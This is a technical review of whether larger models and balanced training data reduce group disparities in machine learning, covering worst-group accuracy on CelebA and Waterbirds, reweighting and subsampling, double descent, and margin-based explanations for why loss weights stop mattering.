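# Do larger models and balanced training data reliably reduce group disparities in machine learning?

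## The belief, and the terms needed to test it

A group disparity is a difference in a model's error rate between groups of people or cases. It can be large even when the model's overall accuracy is high, because a small group has little effect on the average.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a standard image-recognition network, ResNet50, to tell blond hair from dark hair in CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. The 162,770 training photographs included 1,387 of blond men. The network classified 94.8% of new photographs correctly, but only 41.1% of those in its worst group. Using the same collection, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, identified blond men as the group with the most errors. Only 180 of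 the 19,962 test photographs show blond men, so 41.1% means 74 right and 106 wrong. Those 106 errors lowered overall accuracy by about half a percentage point.

The network classified at least 99.9% of the training photographs correctly in every group, including blond men, and the failure showed up only on faces it had not seen. The 41.1% figure also depends on how the network was trained. The 2019 experiment used default settings and kept training until the network fitted nearly all the training photographs. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tuned the settings and chose when to stop by the worst group's accuracy on held-out photographs, and the same kind of training then reached 79.7% on the worst group. That takes held-out photographs with gender labels, which are costly to make. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025)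 repeat the warning in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that a model can have high average accuracy and do no better than guessing on its smallest groups.

### Four premises

Many people who build such models expect the problem to shrink as models grow, and expect balanced training data to deal with whatever is left. Spelled out, the expectation has four parts:

1. Larger models make fewer errors on new data, on average.
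2. Small groups share in that gain.
3. Where a gap remains, the model has had too few examples of the group that fares worse.
4. Equal numbers of examples from each group therefore give equal performance.

The least controversial claim is that larger models do better on average. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, call it "accepted empirical wisdom". Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives two reasons. A network with more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) can represent more patterns, and among the many solutions that fit the data, larger networks tend to learn simpler ones.

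This does not imply that small groups share in the gain. Average error is a weighted sum of the groups' errors, and the weights are the groups' shares of the data. In CelebA, a larger network could misclassify all 180 blond men, up from 106, and the average error would rise by less than 0.4 percentage points. A slight improvement on the other 19,782 photographs would more than offset that. So the claim needs evidence from experiments that report each group's error separately.

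Commercial face classifiers that fail on darker-skinned women are a well-known illustration of the idea that gaps come from missing examples. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, use them as their example of what happens when a dataset leaves out part of the population. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, say it is standard practice to assume that balancing the data, so that each group has equal numbers, always gives the best performance, and they dispute that assumption. Idrissi and colleagues likewise question what they call the mantra "just collect more data".

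The following sections test these premises, first model size and then the numbers of examples. The premises can fail separately. Larger models might help every group while balancing does nothing, or a shortage of examples might cause one gap but play no part in another, where one group's labels are less reliable.

### Groups and features

Each training example has an input, such as a photograph, and a label, which is the correct answer. It may also have an attribute, a further property such as the person's gender or the picture's background. A group is a subset of the data that shares both a label and an attribute, such as blond men, or only an attribute, such as women. Work on photo datasets like CelebA mostly uses the first definition, while work on medical images and face recognition mostly uses the second. The choice matters because a model can be equally accurate on men and women overall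 and still fail on blond men.

In this report, a minority group is one with few training examples, whatever its share of the population. LaBonte and colleagues also use the term for a group that is smaller than another in the same class. By that definition, the 66,874 non-blond men in CelebA are a minority, because there are slightly more non-blond women.

A core feature predicts the label in every group, while a spurious feature predicts it only in the majority groups. In telling waterbirds from landbirds, the bird's shape is a core feature and the water behind it is a spurious one. Models come to rely on spurious features because these features can predict the label very well on the training data.

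Ordinary training, which the technical literature calls empirical risk minimisation, looks for the model $f$ that makes the average loss over all $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

The loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the model's answer for input $x_i$ gets further from the label $y_i$. Grouping the terms of the average loss gives $\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}L_g$, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$ and $L_g$ is the average loss on them. In CelebA, blond men have a weight of 0.0085 in that sum. The objective doesn't distinguish between lowering their loss and slightly lowering everyone else's, if both reduce the average by the same amount.

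### The four standard datasets

Most experiments on this question use the same four datasets, which Hill and colleagues still treated as the standard benchmarks in December 2025. The counts below are for the training data.

| Dataset | Label | Group sizes by attribute | |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | blond | women 22,880 | men 1,387 |
| | not blond | women 71,629 | men 66,874 |
| Waterbirds | landbird | on land 3,498 | on water 184 |
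| | waterbird | on land 56 | on water 1,057 |
| CivilComments | not toxic | no identity named 148,186 | identity named 90,337 |
| | toxic | no identity named 12,731 | identity named 17,784 |
| MultiNLI | contradiction | no negation 57,498 | negation 11,158 |
| | entailment | no negation 67,376 | negation 1,521 |
| | neutral | no negation 66,630 | negation 1,992 |

In CelebA, 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond. Gender alone is a poor guide to who is blond, since most women are not, but a network that uses a male face to rule out blond hair will be right for 98% of the men.

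Waterbirds is an artificial dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made for their 2019 paper by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another, using ocean or lake for water and bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. In the training set, they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so a rule that looked only at the background would get 4,555 of the 4,795 pictures right. In the test set, they split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. This gives enough rare cases to measure but makes a plain test average misleading, so researchers usually weight the group accuracies by the training proportions. Hill and colleagues point out that some of the species labels are wrong, but most papers, including theirs, keep the wrong labels so that results stay comparable.

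The table of Waterbirds counts in Idrissi and colleagues swaps the two bird labels. Landbirds are the majority class, with 3,498 on land and 184 on water, and the smallest group is the 56 waterbirds on land.

CivilComments is a dataset of online comments, and the task is to identify the toxic ones. Its attribute is whether a comment mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBT, black, white, Christian, Muslim or another religion. Of the comments that mention an identity, 16.4% are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the rest. A filter that has learned this association will remove harmless comments because they mention an identity. A moderator might worry most about this group, but it is far from the smallest, with 90,337 comments in the training data. A second version of the dataset records the eight identities separately, and worst-group results from the two versions are not comparable.

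Each example in MultiNLI is a pair of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word ("no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing") in the second sentence, because the people who wrote the sentences used such words when they needed a contradiction. Of the pairs with a negation word in the second sentence, 76.1% are contradictions. Of the four datasets, only MultiNLI has labels that are already balanced, with 68,600 to 68,900 examples per label. In the other three, the larger class outnumbers the smaller by 3.3 to 1 (Waterbirds), 5.7 to 1 (CelebA) and nearly 8 to 1 (CivilComments).

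### Model size

A model is overparameterised when it has enough parameters to fit every training example without error. The interpolation threshold is the size at which training error first reaches zero. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) expect a network with two classes to need at least as many parameters as training examples to reach this threshold. With more classes, they multiply the number of examples by the number of classes. When they trained small networks on 4,000 images of handwritten digits in ten classes, the threshold was about 40,000 parameters, as expected. ResNet50 has 23.5 million parameters, or roughly 144 for every training photograph in CelebA.

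Statistics textbooks used to teach that test error follows a U-shaped curve as models grow. It falls while the model is too simple, then rises as the model starts to fit chance patterns in the training sample. Belkin and colleagues found that test error peaks near the interpolation threshold and then falls again, typically to below the bottom of the U. They called this curve double descent.

They explain the peak by the number of fits available. A model with just enough parameters to fit the data can do so in almost only one way, and that fit is contorted. Past the threshold, many fits are available, and training tends to produce a smooth one with small coefficients. In one demonstration, they fitted curves through the same ten points with 40 features and with 4,000. The overall size of the coefficients was about 695 for the smaller model and 159 for the larger, whose curve looked smoother.

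Double descent is good support for the premise that larger models do better on average, but even that support has limits. Belkin and colleagues calculated that fitting ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in a thousand classes, might take a billion parameters, more than many of the networks trained on it have. Wilson adds that large language models are often not overparameterised. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the double descent curve generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models or of vision transformers, the image networks that share their architecture. One likely reason is early stopping, which means halting training before the model fits all the training data and which removes the peak in the curve. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review from November,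 describes the effect as well established in experiments but not yet fully explained by theory for deep networks.

"Larger" can therefore mean that a network grows past the point where it fits every training example, or that it grows while remaining well short of that point. Evidence about one kind of growth may not apply to the other. In both cases, the double descent curve plots average error, so it doesn't show how error changes for a particular group such as blond men.

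Memorising a training example means fitting it through its own noise, in a way that does not carry over to new examples. A network past the threshold can always reach zero training error by memorising the examples that its general rule gets wrong. Sagawa and colleagues used the word informally in 2020, for networks that fitted every blond man in the training set but misclassified most new ones.

### Ways of balancing

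Developers balance data in three ways. Subsampling discards examples from the larger classes or groups until all are the same size. Developers usually choose the subset before training and keep it fixed. Oversampling keeps all the data but draws examples of the smaller classes or groups more often. Reweighting also keeps all the data and draws it evenly, but multiplies the loss on examples of the smaller classes or groups by a larger factor. Oversampling and reweighting give the same objective when averaged over the random draws.

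Each method can balance either classes, making the numbers equal across labels, or groups, making them equal across combinations of label and attribute. Class balancing needs only the labels, but group balancing also needs each training example annotated with its attribute. Developers sometimes cannot collect these annotations because of cost or privacy.

These methods produce very different training data on CelebA. Class subsampling keeps all 24,267 blond photographs and an equal number of the others, 48,534 in all, but blond men are still only 5.7% of the blond class. Group subsampling cuts every group to 1,387 photographs, leaving 5,548 and discarding more than 96% of the data. Class oversampling shows the network each blond photograph 5.7 times as often as each non-blond one. Group oversampling shows it each photograph of a blond man about 52 times as often as each photograph of a non-blond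 woman. Reweighting applies the same ratios as weights in the loss.

The names cause real confusion, because papers use them differently:

| Term used here | LaBonte and colleagues | Idrissi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| subsampling | subsetting | subsampling |
| oversampling | upsampling | reweighting |
| reweighting | upweighting | not studied |

The "reweighting" that Idrissi and colleagues report thus changes how often each example is sampled, which is called oversampling here. The 2020 paper by Sagawa and colleagues uses "reweighting" for factors in the loss, as here.

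### Measures that can disagree

Worst-group error is the error on the group where the model does worst, and worst-group accuracy is one minus that error. The group gap is the difference in test error between two groups, though some authors prefer the ratio of the two errors. Worst-group error, the gap and the ratio don't always move together. Suppose a change to the model reduces the error on one group from 10% to 4% and on another from 20% to 12%. Worst-group error falls from 20% to 12% and the gap narrows from 10 percentage points to 8, but the ratio rises from 2 to 3.

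| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Error, better-served group | 10% | 4% |
| Error, worse-served group | 20% | 12% |
| Worst-group error | 20% | 12% |
| Group gap | 10 points | 8 points |
| Ratio of errors | 2 | 3 |

Worst-group error and the gap have both improved, but the ratio of error rates has got worse, because the better-served group lost 60% of its errors and the other group only 40%. People in the worse-served group are better off than before, but they are now three times as likely to experience a mistake as people in the other group. The ratio of accuracies moves the opposite way, from 80/90 to 88/96, which is closer to parity.

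The gap can also narrow without helping anyone. If the error rates of 10% and 20% both became 20%, the gap would disappear, but neither group would be better off. A narrower gap therefore means little without the two error rates. Worst-group error avoids this problem, but it is often measured on few test cases. The CelebA test set has 180 blond men, so the choice of photographs alone gives the 41.1% figure an uncertainty of about seven percentage points either way. Small differences between methods on that dataset therefore deserve little weight.

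A further measure concerns what a shared model adds. Two groups may differ in error even when each has a model of its own, because one group's cases are harder or its labels noisier. Bias amplification means that the gap is wider under one shared model than under a separate model for each group. Subramonian and colleagues express it as a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{gap in test error under one shared model}}{\text{gap in test error under separate models}}$$

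If the gap between groups is 5 percentage points with separate models and 8 with a shared model, the ratio is 1.6. Any ratio above 1 counts as amplification. Because the ratio compares only gaps, it can stay at 1 while both groups' errors rise by the same amount.

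## The case that larger models help minority groups

Balancing training data across groups requires group labels, which developers often lack, while a larger model requires only more computing power. If increasing model size alone reduced errors on small groups, it would be the easiest remedy, and it would also help groups that nobody thought to label.

There are decent reasons to expect larger models to help minority groups. A larger network pretrained on a broad collection of photographs may have better features for a new task, including features that work on rare cases. Networks also tend to find smoother fits past the interpolation threshold, which should help small groups as well as large ones. And a large enough network might tell the groups apart from their inputs and fit each one separately.

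### Experiments with ordinary training

*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) was a broad early test of how model size affects worst-group error under ordinary training, when group labels are unavailable. A year earlier, Sagawa and colleagues had found that increasing model size past the threshold raised worst-group error under reweighting, which requires group labels.

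Pham and colleagues varied the depth of ResNet from 18 to 152 layers and the width of ResNet18 from a quarter of its normal size to full size. They also varied the size of VGG, an older image network, MobileNet, a small one built for phones, and BERT, a language model. Some networks were pretrained, meaning they had already been trained on another dataset (ImageNet, for the image networks). Others started from random parameters, or "from scratch".

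The tasks were Waterbirds, MultiNLI, the CelebA blond hair task, and a second CelebA task of deciding whether a person wears lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. Only 4,516 of the training photographs show earrings without lipstick. Most of the image networks trained for 100 passes over the data, which brought average training accuracy to 100% or close to it.

| Task | Worst-group error as pretrained models grow | Worst-group error as models trained from scratch grow |
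|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | falls | flat |
| MultiNLI | falls | flat |
| CelebA, blond hair | flat | flat |
| CelebA, lipstick | flat | flat |

The biggest gain was on Waterbirds, where worst-group error fell by about 18% from ResNet18 to ResNet152. Pham and colleagues don't state whether this means percentage points or a share of ResNet18's error. An error of 60%, for example, would fall to about 42% on the first reading and about 49% on the second.

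Networks trained from scratch didn't improve with the same increases in size, so the number of parameters alone can't explain that gain. Even ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters for 4,795 training photographs, so every ResNet in the depth comparison was already far past the interpolation threshold. More likely, the larger pretrained networks had learned more useful features from ImageNet, and Pham and colleagues suggest that pretraining may be a factor. This could also explain why CelebA showed no gain, since ImageNet has dozens of bird classes and none for hair colour. The experiments don't test this idea.

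Larger models also performed poorly on the worst group. Pham and colleagues compared their results with published ones for group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss of the worst-performing group and therefore needs group labels.

| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 39.5% | 84.6% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 58.4% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 77.7% |

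The two columns come from different papers with different training settings, so they differ in more than method. Still, the gaps are large, and Pham and colleagues recommend a larger pretrained model only to developers who lack group labels. Training settings can also matter more than size. Idrissi and colleagues greatly improved accuracy on blond men through tuning and early stopping, whereas size made no clear difference on that task. Pham and colleagues used the same settings for all sizes in each series, and settings that suit ResNet18 may not suit ResNet152.

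### Pretrained models in 2026

Recent work gives this view only weak support. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public image-text models with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. These models learn from pictures and their captions, and can classify a picture by matching it to written descriptions such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair". They were not trained further on CelebA, so the test measures what larger models learned in pretraining.

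Larger models tended to do better on CelebA's worst group. The rank correlation between size and worst-group accuracy was 0.48, where 1 means that the two orderings match perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. But the larger models were often trained on more data, and the amount of data correlated more strongly with worst-group accuracy, at 0.57.

To isolate the effect of size, Sarridis and colleagues compared every pair of models within 11 sets matched on family, training data, image resolution and patch size. The 26 comparisons overlap, so they are not independent.

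| Measure | Comparisons in which the larger model did better | Mean change with size, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy on ImageNet | 25 of 26 | +2.63 |
| Worst-group accuracy on CelebA | 10 of 26 | −0.56 |
| Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars | 12 of 26 | −4.22 |

UrbanCars is a set of composite images with two spurious features, the background and an object placed beside the car. The CelebA change is close to zero, in line with the flat result from 2021. The most favourable case is a set of four models trained on the same two billion image-text pairs. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 83.3% for the smallest model and 87.6% for the largest, but only 78.9% for the second-largest, so a developer moving up one size could easily have lowered it.

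Some evidence also counts against the idea that larger pretrained models attend less to backgrounds. *$A^2$* (2026) reports that, among vision transformers trained on unlabelled pictures, the attention maps of smaller models located the main object better than those of larger ones. Attention maps show which parts of a picture a network draws on most. This evidence is indirect, since a network could locate a bird poorly and still classify it correctly. But if larger models did better on Waterbirds because they focused better on the bird, one would expect their maps to locate objects better, not worse.

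### A theory of two groups

Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, offer a theoretical explanation for the 2021 results. Their model has a majority group, which makes up a share $\pi$ of the $n$ training examples, and a minority group. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and each group has its own rule for turning that list into an answer $y$, which here is a number and not a category:

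$$\text{minority: } y=\beta_0\cdot x+\varepsilon \qquad \text{majority: } y=\beta_1\cdot x+\varepsilon$$

The coefficients $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ set how much each feature counts, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\tau^2$. The inputs have the same distribution in both groups, so $x$ doesn't reveal its group, even though the same $x$ can have a different right answer in each.

The learner is a random-feature regression, which is similar to a network with two layers:

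$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}a_j\,\sigma(\theta_j\cdot x/\sqrt{d})$$

The first layer's weights $\theta_j$ stay at their random starting values, $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function, and training adjusts only the $N$ output weights $a_j$. Model size is therefore $N$, and the interpolation threshold is at $N=n$. Past the threshold, the theory is about the exact fit whose output weights have the smallest sum of squares.

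Maity and colleagues measure minority risk, the average squared difference between the prediction $f(x)$ and the minority's true value $\beta_0\cdot x$. As $n$, $N$ and $d$ grow in fixed proportions, they prove that minority risk approaches

$$\|\beta_0\|^2B+\tau^2V+\left(\|\delta\|^2M_1+(\beta_0\cdot\delta)M_2\right),\qquad \delta=\beta_1-\beta_0$$

The first term, $B$, is bias, the error that would remain if every training example followed the minority's rule and had no noise. The second, $V$, is variance, which reflects how much noise in the training answers changes the fit. Earlier work on a single group had given the formulas for both.

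The new part, in brackets, is the misspecification error. It arises because one model has to fit two rules, and it disappears when the rules are the same ($\delta=0$). $M_1$ includes the term $\pi(1-\pi)V$ because the difference between the groups' rules acts as extra noise for a model that can't tell the groups apart. The rest of $M_1$ grows with $\pi^2$ and reflects the pull of the majority's rule on the fit.

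In 2022 Maity and colleagues wrote that overparameterisation "always improves" minority performance, meaning that for given data, adding features beyond $N=n$ lowers minority risk. They proved formulas for this risk but inferred the trend from plots of those formulas. The journal version, *How Does Overparametrization Affect Performance on Minority Groups?* (Roy, Maity and colleagues, 2025), is more cautious. It says that increasing model size "either improves or does not harm" minority risk in regression when both groups have the same input distribution, uniform over a sphere.

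### What improves in this theory

Putting numbers into the formulas shows what kind of improvement this is. Suppose that 80% of the data comes from the majority, that the two rules are exact opposites ($\beta_1=-\beta_0$, each of length 1), and that the noise variance is 0.1. Suppose also that there are two examples per input dimension and that $\sigma$ is the common ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero. Writing $\gamma=N/n$ for the number of features per training example, the risks past the threshold work out at about

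$$\text{minority: } 2.46+\frac{0.82}{\gamma-1}\qquad\text{majority: } 0.61+\frac{0.82}{\gamma-1}$$

| Features per example ($\gamma$) | Minority risk | Majority risk | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.11 | 2.25 | 1.85 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 3.28 | 1.43 | 1.85 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 2.55 | 0.70 | 1.85 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2.47 | 0.62 | 1.85 | 4.0 |

Minority risk falls as the model grows, but the entire drop comes from the term that diverges at the interpolation threshold, the peak of the double descent curve. Most of the drop has happened by the time the model has ten features per example. Risk falls by the same amount for both groups, so the gap between them stays the same while the ratio of minority to majority risk more than doubles.

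In the formulas, the difference between the two groups' risks depends on model size only through the smaller of $N$ and $n$. Once $N$ exceeds $n$, adding features can't change the difference, whatever the majority's share or the angle between the two rules. Maity and colleagues conclude that overparameterised models are "unlikely to magnify disparities across groups". In their regression model, this is true of the difference between the risks but not of their ratio.

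The theorem also compares overparameterised models only with one another. In the example, a model with no features would predict zero for everyone and have a risk of 1 on both groups. The largest model's minority risk is more than twice that, because it has learned the majority's rule, which is less accurate for the minority than predicting zero. The example is an extreme case, since the two groups follow opposite rules. If they followed the same rule, the largest model's risk would be about 0.12 for everyone, far lower than that of the model with no features. How much the minority benefits from a large model therefore depends mostly on how closely its rule resembles the majority's.

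Maity and colleagues warn practitioners not to mistake model size for a way to improve minority performance, and they call group DRO and subsampling far more effective.

### The linear model that gives the opposite result

Maity and colleagues began with a simpler learner, ordinary linear regression with $f(x)=a\cdot x$, and found that growth could make minority risk worse. The only way to add parameters to this model is to add input dimensions, so here $\gamma$ means $d/n$. When the two groups share the same rule, risk past the threshold approaches

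$$\|\beta_0\|^2\left(1-\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)+\frac{\tau^2}{\gamma-1}$$

As the model grows, the second term, variance, shrinks, while the first term, the part of the rule that the model cannot learn, grows. With $n$ examples, training can determine the rule in only $n$ of the $d$ directions, and the fitted model gives no weight to the rest.

Which term dominates depends on the strength of the signal relative to the noise. If $\|\beta_0\|^2$ is 10 and $\tau^2$ is 1, risk is 5.3 at $\gamma=1.5$, 6.0 at $\gamma=2$ and 8.25 at $\gamma=5$, and it keeps climbing towards 10, the risk of always predicting zero. If the noise is at least as strong as the signal, risk keeps falling as $\gamma$ grows. Since the groups share a rule in this calculation, when the signal is strong, increasing model size harms the majority as much as the minority.

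Maity and colleagues set the linear model aside because its result disagreed with the experiments of Pham and colleagues. They do have a good reason to prefer random features. In the linear model, each added parameter also adds an input dimension, so a larger model means a harder problem. With random features, the model can grow while the problem stays the same, which is closer to what happens when a developer replaces ResNet18 with ResNet152. But they chose random features partly because the result matches the experiments, so the theory can't count as independent evidence for the experimental results. It shows that the 2021 pattern is possible and gives one mechanism for it.

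### Categories instead of numbers

The experiments are all classification tasks, where the model picks a category, while the theorem covers predicting a number. Maity and colleagues also simulated a classification version, with 400 training examples (about 20 of them from the minority) and between 400 and 2,400 random features. They varied the angle between the two groups' coefficients from 0° to 180° and averaged the results over 20 runs.

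Majority error always fell as the model grew. Minority error fell when the angle was below 90° and rose when it was above 90°. They attribute part of the difference from regression to the difficulty of separating signal from noise in classification, and leave the theory unresolved.

Geometry helps explain why the turning point is 90°. When inputs are spread evenly in all directions, as in the simulation, two rules at an angle of 135° give opposite answers on three quarters of cases. A classifier that learned the majority's rule perfectly would therefore be wrong on about three quarters of the minority, which is worse than chance, so learning that rule better hurts the minority. At 45° the two rules disagree on only a quarter of cases, and most of what the model learns from the majority also applies to the minority.

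So the "always improves" claim fails in the setting closest to the experiments, even in simulations from the paper that proposed it. Still, an angle above 90° is a strong conflict, in which the majority's rule is wrong for the minority more often than right. It's unclear how often real groups differ that much.

### Are identical inputs the worst case?

Maity and colleagues assume that both groups have the same distribution of inputs, and they defend this as the worst case for the minority. If the distributions differed, they argue, a large model could learn to tell the groups apart and in effect model each one separately. It can't do this when the distributions are the same, so a large model that doesn't harm the minority in that case should be even safer when the distributions differ.

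The argument is plausible where the groups follow different rules. A hospital's younger and older patients might show the same symptom for different reasons, and a model given their ages would do better on both groups. But the theorem doesn't cover groups with different inputs, and Maity and colleagues leave that case to future work.

It also doesn't match Waterbirds, where classifying by the bird's shape is right for every group and the network goes wrong by relying on the background. The inputs differ between groups because the images show whether a bird is on land or water, and this difference causes the errors on waterbirds on land. A theory that assumes identical inputs leaves out this problem.

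A larger model may not help minority groups even if it can tell the groups apart, because it can memorise the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set. Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models hurt minority groups on data of this kind, where the inputs reveal the group and a spurious feature offers a shortcut.

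## The case that larger models harm minority groups

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues asked whether making a model larger can lower its average error but raise its error on the worst group. They concentrated on reweighting, which weights each example by the inverse of its group's share of the data. All groups then contribute equally to the objective, so a model can no longer reach a low loss while failing on a small group such as blond men.

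### Two experiments on model size

The CelebA models were ResNet10s, shallower relatives of ResNet50, trained to recognise blond hair. Their width, the number of filters in the first layer, ranged from 1 to 96, and the deeper layers grew in proportion. The Waterbirds models were logistic regressions (linear classifiers that output a probability), trained on random features computed from the output of a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet. The number of random features ranged from 1 to 10,000, with 4,795 training photographs.

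| | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Model that did best on the worst group | width 1 | 90 random features |
| Its worst-group training error | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Its worst-group test error | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Worst-group test error of models with zero training error | over 60% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell on both datasets as the models grew. On CelebA, the large models had an error above 60% on blond men, misclassifying at least 108 of the 180 in the test set. On Waterbirds, they did worst on waterbirds on land, again the smallest group.

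The small models did better on the worst group but worse overall. On CelebA, the width-1 network misclassified 11.3% of photographs, while a width-96 network under ordinary training misclassified 4.6%. Small size also didn't help the worst group without reweighting. Under ordinary training, worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds at every size. The large reweighted models therefore had roughly the same worst-group error as they would have had under ordinary training.

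A large network could in principle use the small network's rule and memorise the examples that the rule gets wrong. It would then have zero training error and a worst-group test error of about 26%. Since a large network can represent this solution, the explanation has to lie in which of the many possible fits training produces.

### Why the weights stop mattering

A linear classifier gives each example a margin $m$, which is positive when the classifier is right and grows with the example's distance from the decision boundary. The logistic loss on a well-classified example is about $e^{-m}$. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its parameters, because this multiplies every margin by the same factor $c$. If the example has weight $\omega$, its loss becomes

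$$\omega\,e^{-cm}=e^{-c\left(m-\frac{\ln\omega}{c}\right)}$$

Weighting an example by $\omega$ therefore has the same effect as shortening its margin by $\ln\omega/c$. Under group reweighting, a photograph of a blond man in CelebA counts about 52 times as much as one of a non-blond woman, and $\ln 52$ is about 4. That weight shortens the margin by 0.4 when $c$ is 10, but by only 0.004 when $c$ is 1,000. The effect goes to zero as $c$ grows during training.

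The example with the smallest margin eventually dominates the total loss, because its term shrinks most slowly. Training therefore moves towards the maximum-margin classifier, the boundary whose smallest margin is as large as possible. Sagawa and colleagues rely on earlier proofs that logistic regression converges to this classifier, whether or not the examples are weighted, if some classifier separates the training data perfectly.

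That argument covers linear models, including those built on random features. For deep networks, the first evidence came from experiments. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as another, in either direction, across several datasets and architectures. The weights had a large effect early in training, but with enough training, the results for most ratios were indistinguishable from those without weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account of why the effect fades. A repeat of the 2018 experiments, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same pattern, including on imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

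One exception to this fading depends on the loss function. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) notes that researchers had shown the fading only for losses with an exponential tail, like the logistic loss above. If the loss fell off as a power of the margin, such as $1/m$, the weighted loss would be $\omega/(cm)$. The factor $c$ would be common to all examples, so the weights would keep their influence however large $c$ grew.

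L2 regularisation, a penalty on the size of the parameters, also preserves some of the effect because it stops $c$ from growing without limit. Byrd and Lipton found this awkward in practice, since the influence of the weights then depends on the strength of the penalty, a seemingly unrelated setting.

Stopping early is another way to keep the effect of re-weighting. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network told the two large classes apart by step 40 but did not separate the two small ones until step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions at a similar pace, with balanced improvement by step 70. In a simplified model that they solved exactly, distinctions between small classes take $\sqrt{R}$ times as long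 to learn as those between large classes, where $R$ is the ratio of class sizes. Suitable weights make the two times equal, but training ends at the same solution with or without them.

### Weights before the threshold

The effect of weights does not disappear all at once at the interpolation threshold. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied a linear classifier with fewer parameters than examples, a common situation when developers retrain only the last layer of a large network. Their theory covers two classes with normally distributed inputs and a squared loss. If the smaller class makes up a share $\pi_+$ of the data, the larger one a share $\pi_-$, and there are $\delta$ parameters per example, the weight on the smaller class that equalises the two error rates is

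$$\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}$$

The usual choice is the first term alone, the ratio of class sizes, which is right only when data are plentiful. When the smaller class has 20% of the data and the classes are far enough apart that the error would be 2.3% with unlimited data, the formulas give the following results.

| Parameters per example | Weight that equalises errors | Error in both classes |
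|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 4 | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 7 | 5.5% |
| 0.3 | 13 | 8.4% |
| 0.39 | 121 | 12.2% |

In this model, the weight needed to equalize the two classes' errors becomes infinite at 0.4 parameters per example, and beyond that no weight can equalize them. Reweighting can therefore fail even when the classifier has fewer than half as many parameters as examples. These results are for classes, but Stromberg and colleagues note that their general framework also allows weights on groups.

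### The cheapest way to fit the data

Because the weights no longer matter, the outcome depends on which classifier has the maximum margin. This is the classifier with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared parameters, among all linear classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1. (Rescaling it doesn't change its predictions.) Training therefore ends at whichever way of fitting the data requires the smallest norm.

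Sagawa and colleagues built a linear model in which these effects are easy to calculate. Each input has one core feature, equal to the label (+1 or −1) plus noise, and one spurious feature, equal to the attribute (+1 or −1) plus noise. The attribute equals the label in the majority groups and has the opposite sign in the minority groups. Each input also has $N$ noise features that carry no information about the label or the attribute, and increasing $N$ makes the model larger.

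When $N$ is large, the noise features of any two examples are almost perpendicular. The model can therefore memorise an example by adding a multiple of its noise features to the parameters, which shifts that example's score and leaves all other scores almost unchanged. Shifting the score by $q$ adds $q^2/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ to the squared norm of the parameters, where $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ is the total variance of the noise features.

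Now compare two ways of fitting all the training examples.

1. The model uses the spurious feature. Majority examples get the margin they need almost for free. Minority examples get a margin of about −1, because their attribute has the wrong sign, so the model has to shift each one by about 2 by memorising it. The cost grows with the number of minority examples.
2. The model uses the core feature. This works equally well for every group, but the core feature is noisy, so a fixed share of all examples falls short of the required margin. The cost grows with the total number of examples.

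If the minority group is small enough, the solution that requires less memorization is to use the spurious feature for most examples and memorize the minority examples from their noise features. Training converges to this solution, which classifies every training example correctly. A new minority example has different noise features, so the spurious feature determines its score and the model predicts the wrong label.

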